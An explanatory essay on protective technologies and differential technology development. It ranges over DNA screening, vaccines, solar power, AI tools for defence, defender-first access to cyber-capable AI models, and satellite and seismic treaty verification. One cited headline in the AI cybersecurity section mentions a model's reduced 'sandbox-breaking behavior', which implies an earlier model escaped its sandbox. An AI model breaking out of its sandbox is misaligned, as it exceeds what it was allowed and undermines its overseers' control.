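# Using technology to help people handle the risks of other technologies

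## How one technology can reduce the risks of another

A *protective technology* reduces the risk from another technology. A seat belt makes driving less dangerous, and a coded lock on a nuclear warhead makes it less likely that someone will set it off without authority. In China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours, also developed methods of defending cities under siege and shared them with states under attack. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks this may be the earliest attempt to speed up one technology to reduce the harm from another.

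People have mostly developed protective technologies after getting hurt. *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, by the cosmologist Max Tegmark (2016), describes a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. People had fire before they had fire alarms and extinguishers, and cars before they had driving schools, seat belts and airbags. This delay was tolerable because people could learn from the accidents. Tegmark doubts that this approach will work for nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the design and building of organisms) or a very powerful future AI, since humanity may get only one attempt at managing them. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), defines existential risks as dangers that would wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. Bostrom wrote that it is unworkable to handle such risks by seeing what happens, limiting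 the damage and learning from it.

The argument is sound for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to learn from it, but it applies less widely than it seems to, because disasters are seldom the only source of lessons. Tegmark himself counts more than a dozen times the world came close to accidental nuclear war, and each was a chance to learn without a war. The people who manage such technologies therefore have to learn from near misses, small accidents, tests and calculations, and they need tools to do so.

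Tegmark's list of remedies includes two kinds of protective technology. Some act on a danger directly. An airbag, for example, works whether or not the driver understands anything about collisions. Others work through people, by helping them notice a danger, estimate it, decide what to do, agree with others, or act. A fire alarm wakes people, who must then leave the building or use the extinguisher, but it does nothing to the fire itself. Protective technologies that work through people are *judgement aids*.

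### Acting on the danger directly

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) sort protective technologies into three groups: those that change a risky technology, those that guard against it without changing it, and those that replace it. They define *risk-increasing technologies* as those that harm society either insidiously or through their potential to cause a catastrophe. Their larger subject is how to lower risk by changing the order in which technologies arrive, but the three groups are useful without that strategy.

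*Safety technologies* modify the risky technology. One of Sandberg's examples is carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the exhaust of a power plant that still burns fossil fuel. Another is the permissive action link, a coded lock that began to reduce the risk of misuse of nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Safety technologies need the cooperation of the people who run the risky technology, who may not want them. For example, the military resented the coded locks, so installation lagged years behind the order to install them, and whoever set the codes may have deliberately chosen all zeros.

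*Defensive technologies* lower the risk without modifying its source. Sandberg includes seat belts, crumple zones, safety glass and airbags because they leave the basic technology of the car as it was. That seems a stretch, since a crumple zone is part of the car's body, and one could as well say that carbon capture leaves the basic technology of the furnace as it was. His chapter also has a clearer example. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption, and he describes the American National Security Agency, Google and others racing to introduce encryption that would withstand it. The new encryption doesn't change the quantum computer. People can adopt a defence like this without asking the owners of the technology that threatens them, and in practice that matters more than exactly which technologies count as defensive.

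*Substitute technologies* deliver similar benefits to a risky technology with less risk. Examples are solar power in place of coal and the chemicals that replaced those that deplete the ozone layer. Substitutes have risks too, so calling a technology a substitute in this sense requires comparing the total risks of both. *The low-carbon risk society* sets out twelve trade-offs between risks for each of solar energy, electric vehicles and refitting buildings to use less energy. In some of these, a risk passes to other people or turns into another type of risk. The number of trade-offs doesn't measure their severity, so it doesn't show that a solar panel is as dangerous as a coal furnace. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, renamed the strategy and kept all three groups.

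Most of these technologies protect against only one danger or a group of related dangers. A vaccine, for example, does not protect against a bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as the reason to doubt that defensive technology could make the world safe if governments regulated advanced AI only lightly, because the defences would have to work in every relevant domain and against every weapon of mass destruction that AI might make available. The paper accepts that defences may still remove some of the risks. This concern is a reason to look for more general protections, and the most general one available is people's ability to foresee problems and deal with them.

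### Working through people

Responding to a danger takes several steps, and different tools help with each. Sensors and diagnostic tests can help people notice the danger, and risk models and forecasts can help them estimate how likely it is and how bad it would be. A person or body with authority then has to weigh the danger against the drawbacks of avoiding it and decide what to do, and a human or machine adviser may lay out the options. Where several parties each control part of the response, they have to agree, so they need ways to check one another's claims and find terms they can all accept. Then someone has to act, which takes equipment and practice.

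Information alone does least for agreement. Tegmark, following the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, traces humanity's slowness over climate change and its brushes with nuclear war to bad Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by changing course alone; in a bad one, everybody follows the incentives they have and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The parties may understand the danger perfectly well. A more accurate estimate will not free them, whereas a reliable way to verify that the others are keeping their side of a bargain might. (Sandberg counts such verification methods among the safety technologies, though they reduce risk only through what people do with the findings. The categories overlap.)

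Some judgement aids, such as a set of rules for running a meeting, are hardly technology in the everyday sense. Sandbrink and colleagues see merit in stretching the word to cover "not only gadgets but also methods, techniques and institution design principles". The engineer Douglas Engelbart took a similarly broad view sixty years earlier in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He is best known for the computer mouse, but the Doug Engelbart Institute says in *Historic Firsts* that technology was not the main focus of his research. His report starts from the premise that the complexity of human problems grows faster than population or output, while the need to solve them becomes more urgent.

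Engelbart defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. This could mean working faster, working better or solving problems that had seemed insoluble. He named four means of doing so. Artifacts are physical objects, including computers, for handling things and symbols. Language supplies the concepts and symbols people think in. Methodology is the set of procedures people use to organise their work on a problem, and training makes them skilled enough to use the other three effectively. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with artifacts, language and methodology. He expected the quickest gains to come from giving people a computer with a display and new methods of thinking and working that would let them take advantage of it.

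In one example from Engelbart's report, an architect uses a computer, which Engelbart calls the "clerk", to design a building on a steep hillside below a road. The architect checks whether sunlight off the windows could blind a driver, and the computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Without the calculation, the hazard might have gone unnoticed until a driver crashed. The computer helps the architect notice the risk and do part of the work of estimating it, but the architect still has to move the window.

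Engelbart defined augmentation as improving people's ability to understand and solve problems of any kind, so it could also help someone plan an attack. Forty years later, Bostrom explicitly connected augmentation to technological risk. He argued that some technologies deserve special promotion because they reduce a broad range of threats. He put superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, first. It has grave dangers of its own, but it could advise on policy and shorten the period in which a dangerous technology exists without an adequate defence. He then named intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance, which can make people smarter, individually and collectively, and make it more feasible to enforce necessary regulation. He concluded that there is a strong prima facie case for pursuing these technologies as vigorously as possible.

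That is a brief argument for so large a recommendation, and the same section of Bostrom's paper suggests an objection. He holds that a development which advances offence and defence equally is, as a rule, neutral for security. Cleverer people can build weapons as well as guard against them, and cheap computing helps both attackers and defenders, so it is unclear why intelligence augmentation would not be neutral too. His defenders could give two replies. First, many disasters come from error, and better understanding removes errors without helping anyone who wanted a disaster. Second, attackers who work alone or in small groups gain little from better ways of reaching agreement, while large societies could gain a great deal. Both replies are plausible, and they suggest that tools that help groups understand problems and reach agreement are safer than tools that simply make individual users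 more capable. Surveillance raises a separate worry, since it makes bad rules easier to enforce as well as good ones.

### One danger, every type of tool

Managing the risk of a dangerous engineered organism requires all of these technologies at once. Someone could, out of malice or by mistake, make a virus that spreads easily and kills a large share of those it infects. Such a mistake is plausible. Bostrom recounts how Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally created a modified mousepox virus with 100% mortality. This virus does not affect humans, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier, and the work quickly appeared in the open literature.

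Laboratories can order custom DNA online, and so can people who mean harm. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with a list of dangerous pathogens and can refuse a match. Screening is a safety technology because it changes the service that creates the risk. Sandberg thinks it must go beyond comparison with a blacklist, which cannot include organisms that nobody has made yet. Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA on their own premises without placing an order, so the check would have to be built into the machine.

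Other safety technologies change the organism. Researchers have proposed giving engineered organisms a genetic code incompatible with that of other life, so that their genes cannot pass into wild species. Sandberg adds that such organisms would need a separate precaution to keep them from gaining an advantage over natural ones. The Safe Genes program of DARPA, the American military research agency, has sought ways to inhibit or reverse gene editing and to clean up spills. These measures help with accidents, but nobody planning an attack would use them.

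Vaccines are the defensive technology, protecting a virus's possible victims without changing the virus. Sandberg would like to see universal vaccines that work against a whole class of pathogens, so that protection exists before anyone knows which one will appear. But in the mousepox case, the modified virus still killed half of the vaccinated mice, compared with all of the unvaccinated ones. Halving the deaths is a large gain, but a human disease that killed half of the vaccinated would still be a catastrophe. One experiment on mice is not enough to predict how well human vaccines would work, and Bostrom concludes from it only that defence is not guaranteed to keep pace with offence.

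When a protective technology is itself risky, a safer one may be able to replace it. For example, some researchers have proposed vaccinating wild animals that harbour a disease by using a transmissible virus to carry the vaccine from one animal to the next. This would be cheap, but it would mean releasing an engineered virus that spreads on its own. Delivering the vaccine without a virus could achieve the same goal with less risk. If a virus is necessary, Sandberg's next choice is a method that keeps the modification from passing to later generations.

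Disease surveillance aids judgement rather than acting directly on the virus or patients. It helps a health authority notice an unusual cluster of cases, and diagnostic tests then help to estimate how fast the infection is spreading. Officials still have to decide on a quarantine, neighbouring states have to agree on what to report to one another, and someone has to release stockpiled supplies. Bostrom's recommendations against pandemics therefore include monitoring and reporting alongside stockpiling antidotes and rehearsing emergency quarantine. These measures depend on each other, because an early warning saves few lives if nobody has prepared a response, and stockpiled vaccines go unused until someone recognises the outbreak.

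### What would count as an improvement

The claim that a tool improves society's capacity to handle risk is measurable only if it means that people suffer fewer or smaller harms with the tool than they would have without it. Better information alone does not meet this test. To compare expected harm, one multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its size, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is lower with the tool, including any harm the tool itself does.

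How much a detector helps depends on how often people already notice the danger and whether they can act on it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an effective response takes five steps, from noticing to acting, and that people who reach a step complete it 80% of the time. They then respond effectively about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). A perfect detector makes noticing certain and raises that to about 41%. If people had noticed the danger only 20% of the time, the same detector would have raised the rate from about 8% to 41%, a gain four times as large. In either case, the detector would make no difference if nobody could act.

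The risks that worry Tegmark and Bostrom are also difficult to study because nobody can count the harms. If an accident has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and a tool halves that chance, the probability of seeing an accident within ten years falls from about 1% to about 0.5%. Ten years without an accident are therefore likely with or without the tool. Researchers have to measure something that comes before the harm, such as how often a sensor misses its target, how close forecasts come to the outcome, or whether a discussion ends in agreement. A good result on one of these measures supports the claim that a tool reduces harm only if the remaining steps between the measure and the harm work as expected. Researchers can check those steps for common dangers such as road crashes and seasonal infections.

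## Choosing which technologies to speed up, and when

A protective technology can't prevent harm until people have it, so when it arrives matters as well as how good it is. *Differential technology development*, an idea from Bostrom, means lowering risk by changing the relative timing of technologies so that protective ones arrive before dangerous ones. This can involve slowing the dangerous technology, speeding up the protective one, or both. Sandberg concentrates on speeding up protective technologies because attempts to hold technologies back have a mixed record, and because researchers welcome new funding and fight cuts.

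### Why the order of arrival matters

Bostrom's *technology completion conjecture* is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. The conjecture implies that an advanced civilisation could get any significant capability it wanted, but not that people will build every possible machine, since there are far too many. Sandberg adds that it may be only one person or a small group who wants the capability.

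If the conjecture is true, a ban on a dangerous technology only delays it. Sandberg considers it luck that nuclear weapons need rare materials and expensive plants. Nobody could have known in advance that a chain reaction wouldn't work with household ingredients. Some future technology may be as destructive as a nuclear weapon and also easy to make.

The conjecture is impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any missing technology is merely late. Militarily useful weather control, which a 1977 convention prohibits, still does not exist, but its absence neither confirms nor refutes the conjecture. The case for working on timing needs only the weaker claim that some bans will fail within the period people care about, and there is good evidence for that. In the 1990s the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, which largely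 failed because people could easily copy the code. In Sandberg's survey, bans did better when the technology needed large and visible facilities, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide and enforce. Nuclear weapons need such facilities, and few people want human cloning. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in battle. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective, though, and the hardest technologies to ban are those that a few people can develop cheaply and out of sight.

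The order in which technologies arrive seems much easier to change than which ones eventually arrive. Engineers in Babbage's day could probably have built his machine, so technical limits had little to do with the delay of some 170 years. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. That is optimistic. Vaccines would have made prevention possible, but Europeans would also have had to carry them across the ocean and give them to people they were conquering.

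### From a prediction to a shorter gap

Sandbrink et al. say the strategy requires people to be able to foresee what technologies will do and to speed up or delay their arrival. They conclude that both are sometimes possible. In practice, the strategy has four steps.

First, someone predicts that one technology will cause harm and that another will reduce it. They then find out what is holding back the protective technology, such as missing basic research, a high price or a lack of demand. Next, a government, charity or company redirects money or changes rules to remove that obstacle. A research grant helps if the science is missing, but does little for a finished product that nobody buys. Finally, someone checks whether the order in which the two technologies arrive, or at least the time between them, has changed.

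The benefit of speeding up a defensive technology depends on how much it shortens the gap between the arrival of a danger and the arrival of the defence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and that each undefended year carries a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of a disaster during the gap is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If a research programme brings the defence forward by four years, the chance falls to about 11%. Delaying the danger by four years would have the same effect. But if the programme's results also bring the dangerous technology forward by four years, the gap is still ten years and the chance of disaster is still 18%, and the dangerous period starts sooner.

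This calculation assumes a perfect defence. If the defence only halves the yearly risk, having it four years early lowers the chance of disaster over the ten years from 18% to about 15%. A mediocre defence may therefore be worth less effort than one would expect from how early it could be ready.

The last of the four steps is the hardest because nobody can observe when a technology would have arrived without the push. The best available evidence comes from forecasts made before the push and from the progress of similar technologies that received no help.

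In 2022, Sandberg, Sandbrink and others presented the strategy as a way to generate options, which people should then assess more broadly. That seems right, because the gap calculation covers only one danger and leaves out what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

### One willing funder can be enough

Slowing a technology usually requires agreement among everyone who could develop it. This is hard because of the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when many people could each take an action that affects everybody, such as releasing an engineered organism, and any one of them could do it alone. Even if they all mean well, their judgements will differ, and the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose twenty laboratories each have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmful release is safe. If they decide independently, there is about a 64% chance that at least one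 will go ahead.

Sandberg points out that protective work benefits from the same arithmetic. If twenty funders each have a 5% chance of recognising a good protective project, there is again about a 64% chance that at least one will pay for it. The project can then go ahead even if the other nineteen misjudge it. He concludes that having funders who judge projects differently is valuable in itself.

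This argument has two limits. First, it assumes that the project is protective. A funder who mistakes a dangerous project for a protective one can also proceed alone, which would be an example of the curse. Second, one funder can pay for an invention but cannot make everybody use it. A foundation could finance a better method of screening DNA orders, for example, but a customer with bad intentions needs only one company that doesn't screen. The argument is strongest for technologies that protect whoever adopts them, even if others don't, such as a vaccine or a more secure phone.

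### Solar power

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the usual examples of deliberate acceleration, and Sandberg thinks each probably brought its technology forward by a decade or more. He also thinks they are bad examples, because each was part of a contest between states and used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Few protective technologies will ever get that level of support.

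Solar power is a better guide. People developed it explicitly as a substitute for fossil fuels, at first perhaps because they feared these would run out, and later because of pollution and climate change. Its benefits were easy to predict, since solar panels produce electricity without burning anything. For a long time solar electricity cost too much to compete with fossil fuels, but its supporters kept improving the components and the wider system around them.

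Solar module prices followed an *experience curve*, falling regularly as producers gained experience. The price of a module fell by about 20% each time the total volume shipped doubled. At that rate, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in volume, bring the price down to about 11% of where it started. Cheaper modules also attract more buyers, whose purchases lead to the next doubling. An early push can therefore have a lasting effect, because someone who pays for panels before they are competitive gets some electricity and also makes the next panels cheaper for everyone.

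The curve alone does not show how much of the fall in price came from early support. Rising sales lower prices, but falling prices also raise sales. Sandberg lists many causes for such curves, including practice on the factory floor, standard designs, better methods and ideas from similar products. He also mentions survivorship bias, since people are more likely to study technologies that succeeded. Without early support, solar power would surely still have become cheap, but nobody can say exactly how much later. Solar power also arrived long after coal, so the support shortened a gap that had already lasted generations.

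Solar power is useful even to buyers who don't care about the climate. Many protective technologies lack this advantage. Few people, for example, would buy a universal vaccine against diseases that do not exist yet. The money for such technologies has to come from somebody who cares about the risk, and it matters more where it goes. Sandberg recommends neglected and unglamorous fields, because researchers usually learn the most from the first studies in a new area. But technologies with an S-shaped growth curve need heavy investment before they take off, and a small early grant may achieve nothing visible. He also prefers simple technologies that improve on existing ones, because entirely new tools may come too late.

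### Speeding up particular uses of AI

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), a memo published by the research group Forethought, applies the same reasoning to AI. It recommends speeding up uses of AI that help people foresee dangers, coordinate, or deal with particular threats. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not expect anyone to bring an important application forward by decades, since companies will build most valuable products soon after they become feasible. They think the most obviously profitable applications might be sped up by only weeks or months, while those that are less profitable or harder to imagine could be sped up by many months or even years.

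Getting a protective technology a few months sooner may matter because AI is advancing so quickly. If a dangerous capability and the protection against it are due at about the same time, a small speedup can decide which comes first. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to speed up a technology.

The first is data, because developers train a model for a task on good examples of that task, and for many protective tasks nobody has collected any. Someone who wants AI to help people avoid serious mistakes could collect known mistakes. A benchmark (a standard test with a score) can help even more, because it gives developers a target and sometimes lets a system learn automatically from its own results.

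The second lever is *scaffolding*, software added around an existing model, for example to divide a long job into steps or connect the model to a database. The next generation of models may make this work obsolete, but it could still be worthwhile if it makes the tool available during a critical period.

The third way to speed up protective research is to give it more computing power. As AI systems take over more research, progress in a field will depend increasingly on how much computing power it gets. Persuading governments or the heads of AI companies to reserve some for protective research could therefore have a large effect.

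Fourth, people have to adopt the technology. A working tool may go unused because it is awkward, because people don't trust it, or because potential users can't risk exposing private information. Better interfaces, a trusted brand and stronger privacy protection would deal with these obstacles. Before a tool is ready, institutions can also prepare to use it.

These levers are plausible, but the estimates of how much time they could save are the authors' judgement. So is the memo's most ambitious recommendation, that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this now. The case for it is strongest for neglected tools, where a few people could account for most of the work being done.

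Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme called "d/acc" in 2023. The "d" stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential development, and "acc" for acceleration. Like Bostrom, Buterin wants to advance technologies that favour defence over attack. He also prefers defences that people can use without a central authority in charge, such as cleaner indoor air and more secure software. This preference would rule out much of the surveillance that Bostrom recommended, and it is hard to reconcile with the memo's third lever, which relies on the few people who control the most computing power. However, some defences, including quarantine and screening DNA orders, work poorly unless someone can make everyone take part.

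Any attempt to make AI more useful for protection may also make AI more capable in general, and so bring its dangers closer. For instance, a benchmark for negotiation could produce systems that are better at all kinds of planning and persuasion. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that training for one task can improve performance on others, and recommend choosing performance measures for which this effect is small. They also leave out learning algorithms and, in most cases, the basic designs of models, because improvements there are usually too general to favour any one application. They argue that some improvement on other tasks is compatible with a gain on the task that matters.

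The gap calculation partly supports them. If a project brings the defence forward by four years and the danger by one, the ten-year gap shrinks to seven, and the chance of disaster falls from 18% to about 13%. But the project may also bring forward other dangers that this defence can't prevent. The reply is therefore strongest for improvements that are hard to use for anything else, such as a specialised collection of data or a better interface for health officials. It is much weaker for software that lets a model work longer on any task.

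### Predicting what a technology will do

The strategy fails if people cannot tell protective technologies from dangerous ones in time. The historian of science David Collingridge described this difficulty as a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and resist change.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against several decades of environmental and safety regulation, mostly American, and finds it real but often manageable. Some new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. Chemists already know what the exhaust gases from a new engine do, for example, so regulators need not wait for people to fall ill. In other cases, strong control makes up for limited knowledge. Engineers cannot calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but there are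 few reactors, competent organisations run them, and designers can add several layers of safety. The article acknowledges that a few decades without many deaths may be too short a test for rare disasters. Risky research is also fairly easy to control, because scientists depend on public funding, which a government can suspend, as the United States did for experiments that make dangerous viruses more transmissible.

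Regulators had much more trouble when scientists had yet to discover how a technology caused harm. Chlorofluorocarbons, once common in industry, seemed harmless until chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer. Harms that depend mainly on how people respond to a technology, as with smartphones and social media, are also hard to foresee. It is also hard to regulate a loosely defined collection of methods under one name. The article gives AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology as examples.

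This suggests asking about particular capabilities, such as whether a system could design a virus. That question might have a useful answer, unlike the question of whether AI will be good or bad. Encryption that can withstand a quantum computer is the ideal case, because mathematicians know how the attack would work before anyone has a machine that can carry it out. Speeding up protection also avoids half of Collingridge's dilemma. The developers of the new encryption still have to predict the danger correctly, but they don't have to defeat an established industry, as someone trying to ban quantum computers would.

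People have made very bad predictions of this kind. When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, Maxim replied, "No, it will make war impossible". In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber.

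Sandberg, who tells both stories, replies that prediction is often unreliable, but not always. It is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built nuclear weapons, physicists could tell they would be far more destructive than conventional ones, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is also easier when progress is steady. Because the cost of reading DNA keeps falling, we can predict that people will soon find it almost impossible to keep their genomes private. And when a technology spreads slowly, people can watch what it does and respond, as they did with cars.

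Maxim could have foreseen that a gun firing hundreds of rounds a minute would kill more people, since rapid fire was its defining feature. His mistake was to trust a long chain of reasoning about how governments would respond, which he had an interest in believing. A rule of distrusting such chains would have caught that mistake, but it would not have helped the Soviet censors judge Ufimtsev's work, which was basic research with no obvious use. Predictions about what a technology will do are therefore most reliable for finished tools with direct effects and least reliable for basic science, so funders should be slower to call basic research protective.

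### Giving defenders access first

Sometimes the same technology is both protective and dangerous. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help a criminal break in. Speeding up its development brings both uses forward. But a company that controls the system can give it to defenders first, which changes the order of access without changing the date of invention.

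OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had given a model that rating. The company therefore limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access through Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders. Other users would get a version with stricter safeguards.

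OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak's two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the company's general models with fewer filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for specialised security work. Applicants must prove their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and restrictions on use, and make legal declarations. On OpenAI's own test of advanced security requests, the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the general model it was based on completed 1.5% with the usual filters and 2% in the Blue tier.

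Such restrictions also hinder some of the people they are meant to help. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work. A hospital's security team, for example, has to wait for access until it is approved.

Anthropic began a comparable programme, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public. Anthropic reasoned that other developers, some of them less careful, would soon have similar capabilities, and that defenders should use the time before then.

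The early results in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were impressive for finding flaws but much less so for fixing them. In about six weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could use. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

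In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had said that it withheld details so that attackers could not use them before users had updated their software. It had also said that it expected many more fixes soon, because maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

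The public record has not supported that expectation. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes by November, only 15 of them since September. VulnCheck, a security company, compared that count with all 37,966 of Anthropic's reported findings, which makes the result look worse than it is, because Anthropic had checked and passed on only some of them. The breakdown in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) implies that maintainers had received about 5,100 valid reports, of which 217 is roughly 4%. Some fixes are probably missing from the record, because maintainers can repair a flaw without announcing it, but 4% is still low after seven months.

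Organisations that repair their own software seem to have done better, though the evidence comes from Anthropic and its partners. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that these figures come from only 33 organisations and that more than 9,300 patches had followed. That is many more patches than in the open-source projects, but few compared with the number of vulnerabilities.

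None of these figures measures how many attacks the programme prevented. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. This might mean that defenders fixed the flaws first, or that most were never attractive to attackers. Firefox is probably safer with 271 fewer vulnerabilities, but it is much less clear that a volunteer with a long list of unrepaired flaws is safer than before, particularly once attackers have models that can find the same ones.

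Both companies have since widened access. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers, each with its own entry requirements. The least restricted tier is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets its members together with the American government. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved users. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The defenders' advantage now depends on whether the public version's filters hold, whether the vetting keeps attackers out, and whether competitors release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

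The obstacle has moved from finding flaws to checking and repairing them. Anthropic has begun to support an open-source foundation that helps maintainers sort through reports, and offers maintainers a tool for scanning their own projects. Those who use the tool have to do more of the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and had examined 34 of them by early November, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities. For projects like his, paying someone to help repair flaws would probably achieve more than another improvement in finding them.

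## Instruments that detect danger and verify agreements

The volunteers who maintain open-source software receive more warnings than they can check, and anyone who relies on an instrument to detect danger can have the same problem. Detection has three stages: a sensor produces a signal, a rule determines which signals set off an alarm, and a person or institution decides how to respond. A kitchen smoke detector, for example, sounds when smoke passes a threshold. A lower threshold would detect more fires, but it would also cause more false alarms from burnt toast, and people take out the battery when there are too many false alarms.

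States have long used sensors to check that rivals are keeping to nuclear treaties and to warn of nuclear attack, and this history is unusually well documented. Officials who suspect a rival of cheating usually have weeks or months to check again, but officers who see a missile warning have only minutes to assess it.

### Counting missiles from space

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements, together known as SALT I, that limited long-range missiles and the defences against them. Each side would watch the other with its own "national technical means", a euphemism mainly for spy satellites, and both promised not to interfere with these systems. The agreements did not provide for inspections on the ground.

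The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes two types of American satellite. CORONA, which first succeeded in August 1960, dropped its film to Earth in a capsule, and analysts in Washington might wait several days to see the pictures. The pictures covered huge areas and showed buildings, submarines and aircraft, but few technical details. From 1963, GAMBIT photographed a small number of places in enough detail for analysts to estimate, for example, a missile's range.

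By 1968 analysts were confident enough to report that the Soviet Union had started no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. They had not seen any, and they believed that the CORONA satellites would have photographed one if it existed. Verifying a treaty depends on this kind of reasoning. One photograph of a forbidden missile site can prove a violation, but the inspecting state usually finds no violation and has to decide whether that means the other state is complying.

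Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said in 1972 that confidence in these estimates had allowed President Nixon to enter the negotiations. Helms was opening a classified exhibition about CORONA, where praise was expected, but an earlier budget decision supports his claim. In 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, a planned satellite that would combine CORONA's coverage with GAMBIT's detail. The administration reversed the decision after intelligence officials pointed out that the American proposals for the talks assumed HEXAGON's photographs would be available.

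Satellites could not verify everything the negotiators wanted to limit. One idea was to ban tests of missiles that carry several warheads. Such a missile releases several objects in space, but so did the spy satellites when they dropped their film. Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the satellites, reported that his office had searched unsuccessfully for a definition that distinguished the two. According to a declassified NRO paper, limits on the number of weapons are generally easier to verify than limits on their quality. Analysts can count launchers from above more easily than they can tell what type of warhead a missile carries.

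The people who ran the satellites were less confident than the treaty's negotiators. One NRO officer wrote that the office's representative needed to "temper the optimism" of the others. The office also calculated that, in the worst case, monitoring a treaty might take six HEXAGON and six GAMBIT missions a year instead of four of each, partly because mobile missile defences could be hidden in built-up areas.

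Secrecy was another difficulty, because a satellite can deter cheating only if the other side believes it would be caught, a point made in another declassified NRO paper, from 1977. Legislators also had to know a satellite existed before it could reassure them. In 1969 the head of NASA proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite just for verification, but the government did not adopt the idea. Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, rejected a plan to admit in 1972 that the country had spy satellites. President Carter later admitted it in a speech, and History News Network's *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance* attributes his decision to the need to persuade the public that the government could catch Soviet violations.

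### Listening for nuclear tests

The United States used other satellites, called Vela, to monitor the partial test ban of 1963. They could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere or in space. The 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits those too, and its monitoring network uses stations on the ground to detect them.

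The network's design includes 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and about 90% of them are running, according to *The International Monitoring System* by the CTBTO, the organisation that builds and oversees the network. Fifty primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations measure shock waves in the ground. Eleven hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, where it can travel very far, and 60 infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low for people to hear.

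These three methods can show that an explosion occurred, but not that it was nuclear. The remaining 80 stations therefore sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which the laboratories help to identify. An explosion in the atmosphere releases plenty of them, but one underground may release very little if the rock seals it in. The best evidence of a hidden test may therefore be only a shock wave that looks like an explosion's.

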